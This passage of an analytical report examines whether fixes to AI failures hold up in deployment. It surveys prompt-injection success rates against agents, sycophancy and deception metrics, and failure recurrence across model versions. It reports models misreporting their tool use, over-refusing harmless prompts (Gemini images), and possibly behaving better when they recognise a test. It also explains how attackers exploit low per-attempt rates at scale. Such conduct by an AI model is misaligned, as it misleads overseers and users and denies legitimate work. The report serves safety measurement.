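Even if the agent rarely ignores legitimate instructions by mistake, those mistakes could matter, because most documents are harmless. If one document in 10,000 contains an attack and the agent ignores a legitimate instruction in 0.1% of the others, it will make about ten of these mistakes for every attack it encounters.

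The training gives the defender some reason not to over-refuse, since it must complete the original task to earn its reward. Wallace and colleagues list over-refusal among the things they measured but report no result for it. In its post, OpenAI says that tests designed to measure over-refusal found no loss, but it gives no figures either. OpenAI may well be right, but the figures are important because results can differ between tests. In earlier self-play experiments, Llama 3.1 8B improved on one test of harmless requests while getting much worse on another.

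### Google's and Anthropic's results

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi et al., 2025) describes Google's work to protect its Gemini models. Wallace and colleagues group this study with earlier projects that either prompted a language model to write attacks or trained one on narrow goals in a few environments. They present GPT-Red as an advance mainly because it covers a wider range of tasks and received more training.

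VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that Google claimed Gemini 3 was more resistant to attacks but did not publish attack success rates. In an outside test by Gray Swan, attacks succeeded as much as 92% of the time against models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better, but 63% of attacks on it still succeeded when the attacker had 100 attempts.

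Anthropic has since published attack success rates, which vary widely with the agent's environment. For Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attack program succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in a programming environment. Additional safeguards reduced this to 2.09%. In the browser, attackers hijacked the agent about 31% of the time before safeguards took effect.

The next model, Claude Opus 5, did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios Anthropic tested. This doesn't show that the true failure rate is zero. If attackers could break 2% of all similar scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no failure about 7% of the time.

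Anthropic's results don't show that a searcher trained by reinforcement learning is necessary. Wallace and colleagues cite the company's earlier work as an example of training models to resist attacks written by people, generated by prompted language models or found in real use. Anthropic may have changed its methods since then, and its models differ from OpenAI's in many other ways, so comparing the two companies' results can't show which source of attacks works best.

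### A test from outside OpenAI

The most useful outside check on GPT-5.6 comes from Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic published the probability that an attacker succeeds on one attempt, or within 15 attempts, against its own models and several others. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces these results.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
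|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Not given | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Not given | 43.9% |

The test contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, covering programming, tool use and control of a computer screen, according to TechFeed. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American AI institutes. It is therefore more independent than a purely internal test, but Anthropic still helped design a test in which its own model came first.

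That is less of a concern when comparing two OpenAI models. Sol was hardly more resistant than GPT-5.5 on this test, although OpenAI's tests showed clear progress from each version to the next. Sol may have learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks in particular. Alternatively, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had trained with an earlier searcher, may already have gained most of the available protection against attacks like these. In that case, the method may have worked, but switching to GPT-Red added little. Results for GPT-5.1 on the same test would help distinguish the two explanations.

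TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives attack success rates from OpenAI's indirect tests of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Luna the most resistant by a small margin. In the test that Anthropic reported, Luna was the least resistant of the three, and attackers succeeded against it more than twice as often as against Sol. Resistance to GPT-Red is evidently a poor guide to which of these models will best withstand other attackers.

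Neither source shows how GPT-5.6 would fare against an independent attacker who studies it closely. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's figures come from its own evaluation framework and that independent testing is still needed. VentureBeat reports that in an evaluation of GPT-5.2 by the testing company Promptfoo, jailbreak success rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attack could continue over several turns, which suggests how much the form of an attack can matter. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are different failures, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks over several turns.

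In a September revision to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers its next model, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to the failed human attacks on GPT-5.6.

### Why low success rates still matter

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

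P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). GPT-Red's direct attacks on Sol succeeded 0.05% of the time. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would give about a 5% chance of at least one success, and it would take about 1,400 attempts to reach 50%.

Real attempts are not independent. The published results make it possible to compare the formula with what happened:

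| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The results for Opus 4.5 come from an older test, so they are not comparable with the others. In every row, repeated attempts helped the attacker less than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is still 1%, but the average chance of success within 100 attempts is 43% instead of 63%.

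The formula therefore tends to exaggerate the danger when an attacker keeps trying similar attacks on the same target. It can also understate the danger, because an attacker who learns from each failure may become more successful. GPT-Red learns this way, and one attack it submits may be the product of many trial runs, so a 4% success rate per submission is not the same as 4% per message sent to the model.

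An attacker can exploit a low success rate by targeting many people at once, as well as by targeting one person repeatedly. If 10,000 agents read the same malicious web page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, the expected number of successful attacks is 20. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which users will be affected.

Schneier concludes that prompt injection can't be prevented in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A commenter on the post disputes the first claim, arguing that the research behind it concerns jailbreaks and that future models might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. If such a design works, it could protect against attacks that no search has found, which training on more attacks can't guarantee.

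Until then, the harm from a successful attack depends largely on what the agent is allowed to do. TechRepublic recommends giving agents only the access a task needs and requiring human approval for payments, data exports and destructive operations. OpenAI advises Atlas users to stay logged out of websites when the task allows it, and to read confirmation requests carefully. An injection that makes the agent try to send money will fail if the user notices the confirmation request and declines it.

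## Whether fixed failures return in ordinary use

A failure mode recurs if real users encounter it again after developers have tried to fix it, whether in the repaired model or a later version. The laboratory studies by Sagar, Lee, Liu, Paulus and their colleagues did not track any repaired model in ordinary use. OpenAI's accounts of ChatGPT Atlas and GPT-Red concern real products, but they do not report how often attacks succeeded against users before and after a fix. None of this work measures how often failures found by reinforcement learning recur, so it provides no direct evidence for the fifth premise, that the gain holds in ordinary use.

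Better measurements exist for failures that developers found in other ways, mainly through users' complaints and by monitoring conversations. These measurements show what good evidence would look like and how much failure rates can change from one version to the next, but they can't show that a reinforcement-learning search works.

### What would show a lasting fall

Developers need to measure the failure rate before and after the fix, using the same scorer and comparable traffic. Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of medical questions and on nothing else. If medical questions fall from 1% of requests to 0.5%, its overall failure rate halves without any fix.

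The effect of the fix is harder to separate from the effects of other changes released at the same time, as with the update to ChatGPT Atlas. The cleanest solution is an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to one of two versions during the same weeks. If the versions differ only in the fix, any difference in results beyond chance is due to the fix.

Such a test requires many graded responses when failures are rare. If a failure occurs in 40 of every 100,000 responses and a fix halves that rate, developers have to grade about 120,000 responses from the original model and as many from the fixed one to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. They have to keep measuring in later months and versions to find out whether the failure returns.

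### Sycophancy and deception around GPT-5

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects. In a later explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI said that offline evaluations (tests on a fixed set of messages) had generally looked good and that users in A/B tests had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off. People may enjoy flattery, so an A/B test that measures approval can miss sycophancy.

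OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to make GPT-5 less sycophantic. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use and used the score as a reward in training. On an offline test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

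This is good evidence that the failure became less common, because both models answered real users over the same period. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from the new reward. The system card also doesn't say whether the same scorer was used to train GPT-5 and to measure the result. If it was, GPT-5 could have learned to exploit what the scorer misses.

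The same system card reports on deception, which includes false claims about what the model has done. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model impossible tasks in training and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. OpenAI then compared the model with its predecessor, o3.

| Where OpenAI measured deception | o3 | GPT-5 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an insurmountable obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
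| Web research with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Conversations representative of ordinary use | 4.8% | 2.1% | 56% |

Rates fell least in ordinary conversations, as one would expect if the training helped most in situations like those it used. False alarms could also make this fall look smaller than it was. The rates in the last row come from a monitor that reads the model's private reasoning and detects an estimated 84% of deceptive responses. If it also wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, the true rate fell from about 4.6% to about 1.3%, a 71% reduction.

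### Sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers failures that are much rarer but can do great harm. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal responses and others by rating the model's responses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the resulting update to 3 October. The table compares the updated model with the version of GPT-5 from 15 August.

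| Subject of the conversation | Undesired responses in a hard offline test | Fall in the test | Estimated fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% to 3% | 94% | 80% |

Here too, two of the three drops were smaller in real traffic than in the test. Clinicians counted 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

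The traffic estimates depend heavily on how accurately a detector identifies the relevant conversations. OpenAI estimates that only 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so false alarms can easily make up much of what a detector flags. A small change to the detector could alter the measured failure rate even if the model stayed the same. OpenAI warns that future measurements may not be comparable with these.

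The company had made other changes, such as sending sensitive conversations to safer models and expanding access to crisis hotlines. For self-harm, it attributes the 65% fall to both the improved model and additional safeguards, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of retraining alone.

### Failure rates in later versions

The most useful evidence about recurrence comes from a 2026 study by OpenAI researchers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used the same graders on real ChatGPT conversations with four successive models that reason before they answer. They examined about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. These are some of the failure rates per 100,000 responses:

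| Failure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Only the last two failures became steadily rarer. The rate of hateful responses tripled, halved and then doubled. The first two models had about 200,000 conversations each, so their rates correspond to roughly 23 and 76 hateful responses, a difference too large to be due to chance. A comparison of only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 would have shown a 53% fall and missed the return to GPT-5.1's level one version later.

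The changes don't necessarily come from the models, because rates often varied more from week to week within one version than between versions. This was partly because users' requests changed and perhaps also because OpenAI adjusted the system's instructions. The study doesn't identify which failures OpenAI tried to fix between versions, so the table doesn't show whether those fixes failed.

Three other failures look more like recurrences. The first is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. It was more common in GPT-5.1 than any other misaligned behaviour in the study, fell to 11.0 per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.2, and rose to 35.2 in GPT-5.4. False statements about tools rose from 65.0 in GPT-5.2 to 206.8 in GPT-5.4, although OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to be honest when its tools failed.

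Responses that encouraged emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 in OpenAI's reasoning models, about five months after OpenAI reported cutting them by 80% in ChatGPT's default model. The figures cover different models, so they can't be read as a single trend, but they suggest that a fix in one model may not carry over to related models.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues collected these rates to test a way of predicting them before release. They take recent conversations with the current model, remove its last response and have the new model write a replacement. Graders count the failures in the replacements, then check the prediction against real traffic after release. The study builds on work OpenAI published in December 2025 on evaluations made from production traffic, and uses refined versions of that work's categories of misaligned behaviour.

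Developers could test a fix the same way, by replaying one set of conversations with a model trained with the fix and a copy trained without it. Using the same conversations and graders for both would avoid two of the main problems with before-and-after figures. Each replay covers a single response, so the comparison would not show how users adapt to the repaired model.

The predictions are useful but uneven. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, equivalent to predicting 15 failures, or about 7, when the true number is 10. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their predictions after the release but before looking at the traffic data. Overall, their method did no better than assuming that every failure rate would stay the same as in the previous model, but it did better on most failures whose rates changed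 substantially. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, about one twenty-first of the real rate. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to reduce.

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that WildChat predicted real failure rates to within a factor of about three on average for three recent models. The errors were about 37 times larger for failures involving tools and long tasks, which are largely missing from WildChat. So this approach could independently check a repaired chatbot, but not yet an agent exposed to prompt injections.

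### Keeping a test set of old failures

A regression is a failure that returns or gets worse in a new version. It can happen when developers build the new version from a base model that never had the fix, or when later training changes the weights the fix had adjusted. GPT-5's fast model, for example, did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests of threatening hate and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's researchers judged the sexual failures low in severity.

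Developers usually guard against old failures returning by keeping every input that once caused a failure and testing each new version of the model on all of them. OpenAI has one such test, Challenging Prompts, made from real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. These tests take few resources to run and can catch an old failure before users do.

The Challenging Prompts test is a poor guide to how often users will see a failure. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, compared with 12 for replayed conversations. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for example, failures involving violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the test, while their real rate fell by almost half.

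Three of the six wrong predictions concerned extremism, because all four models had a failure rate of 0% on that part of the test while the real rate kept changing. A test set has gone stale when every model passes it, which is why OpenAI had already decided to stop publishing an older test of disallowed requests. A set can also go stale because developers train on its prompts or users start making different requests.

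Models may also recognise a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of its attempts at traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, an old failure could disappear from test results and still occur in ordinary use. Developers can slow the test set's decline in reliability by rewording old failures, adding recent ones from real conversations and withholding part of the set from the people who train the model.

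### Correction and over-correction in image generators

Two older cases show how a fix for images can go wrong after release. OpenAI changed its image generator DALL·E 2 after early users flagged biased pictures. The news site ForkLog dates the change to July 2022. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the change applied when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

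That result could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%, and OpenAI gave no figures from ordinary use. The evaluation also scored more diversity as better, so it could not detect diverse pictures made for prompts that called for something specific.

Google ran into that problem in February 2024. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, announced that the company had paused Gemini's images of people three weeks after launching the feature, because some were inaccurate or offensive. Google explained, as quoted in The Decoder (2024), that its tuning to show a range of people had not allowed for prompts that clearly should not produce a range, and that the model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless prompts. A test set that contained only prompts like "a firefighter" would have made the repair look successful. Developers also need to test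 prompts that determine who should appear, such as a request for a group of people from a particular place and century.

In Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024), Raghavan says he can't promise that Gemini won't occasionally produce embarrassing or offensive results, only that Google will act when it identifies a problem. This promise is realistic, but it means users will be the first to discover that a failure has returned.

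OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering the model's training data for safety created or amplified bias against some groups. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that, for the next model, OpenAI relaxed the broad filters for sexual and violent images and used more specific ones, which reduced a bias against generating women. Developers who relax an old fix should check whether the failure it was meant to prevent has come back.

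### What a test without failures shows

Suppose developers run a repaired model on n independent requests, chosen at random from ordinary use, and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on about 0.3% of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 requests is 5%. A test of 1,000 requests with no failures therefore rules out higher rates with 95% confidence, but a rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. For n requests, the limit is approximately 3/n. With 100,000 requests it is 0.003%, or 30 failures in a million uses. Sheahan and Carroll give the same 0.003% figure for their WildChat sample.

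The limit rises if the grader misses failures. For a test of 1,000 requests, a grader that catches 84% of failures raises the limit from 0.3% to about 0.36%. The calculation doesn't apply to requests written by a searcher, because they are not a random sample.

Developers who know which failure mode they have fixed can put a much tighter bound on how often it still occurs with the same number of tests. Suppose the failure can occur only in one kind of request, which makes up 0.1% of traffic. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about one of them. If the developers instead test 1,000 random requests of that kind and find no failures, they can put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate for those requests, or three failures per million requests of all kinds. They would still need the broader sample to detect failures that the fix had moved elsewhere.

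### Forecasting rare failures

Running each prompt many times makes a test more informative, because a model that answers a prompt safely once may still fail on one attempt in 1,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this failure rate the prompt's elicitation probability, and use it to predict failures that a small test has not yet produced.

They look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, they expect

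−log Q(n) = c · n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that they estimate from the ten worst prompts in the test. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 fails with a probability of about 0.00001%, and the worst in 1,000 with a probability of 0.034%. The natural logarithms of these are about −16 and −8, so a tenfold increase in prompts halves the size of the logarithm. The forecast is then e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and e⁻², or 13.5%, for the worst of 100,000. The developers would have seen almost no sign of trouble in their test, but should expect a prompt that fails about one time in seven once use grows a hundredfold.

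The team tested this on Claude models, using prompts that another model wrote to obtain information about dangerous substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability that any single prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

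For this purpose, a tenfold error is tolerable when the forecast is one in a billion but not when it is one in ten. In a smaller, more realistic experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any prompt would fail more than half the time.

Developers could make such a forecast before and after a fix. A replay test might show no failures on either the worst or the average prompt, even though the elicitation probabilities show that the fix only made failures on those prompts less likely. Jones and colleagues also see forecasting as a complement to searching for failures directly.

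The experiments drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. They did not cover cases where users find new uses for a model or attackers change their methods, as attackers are likely to do after a fix.
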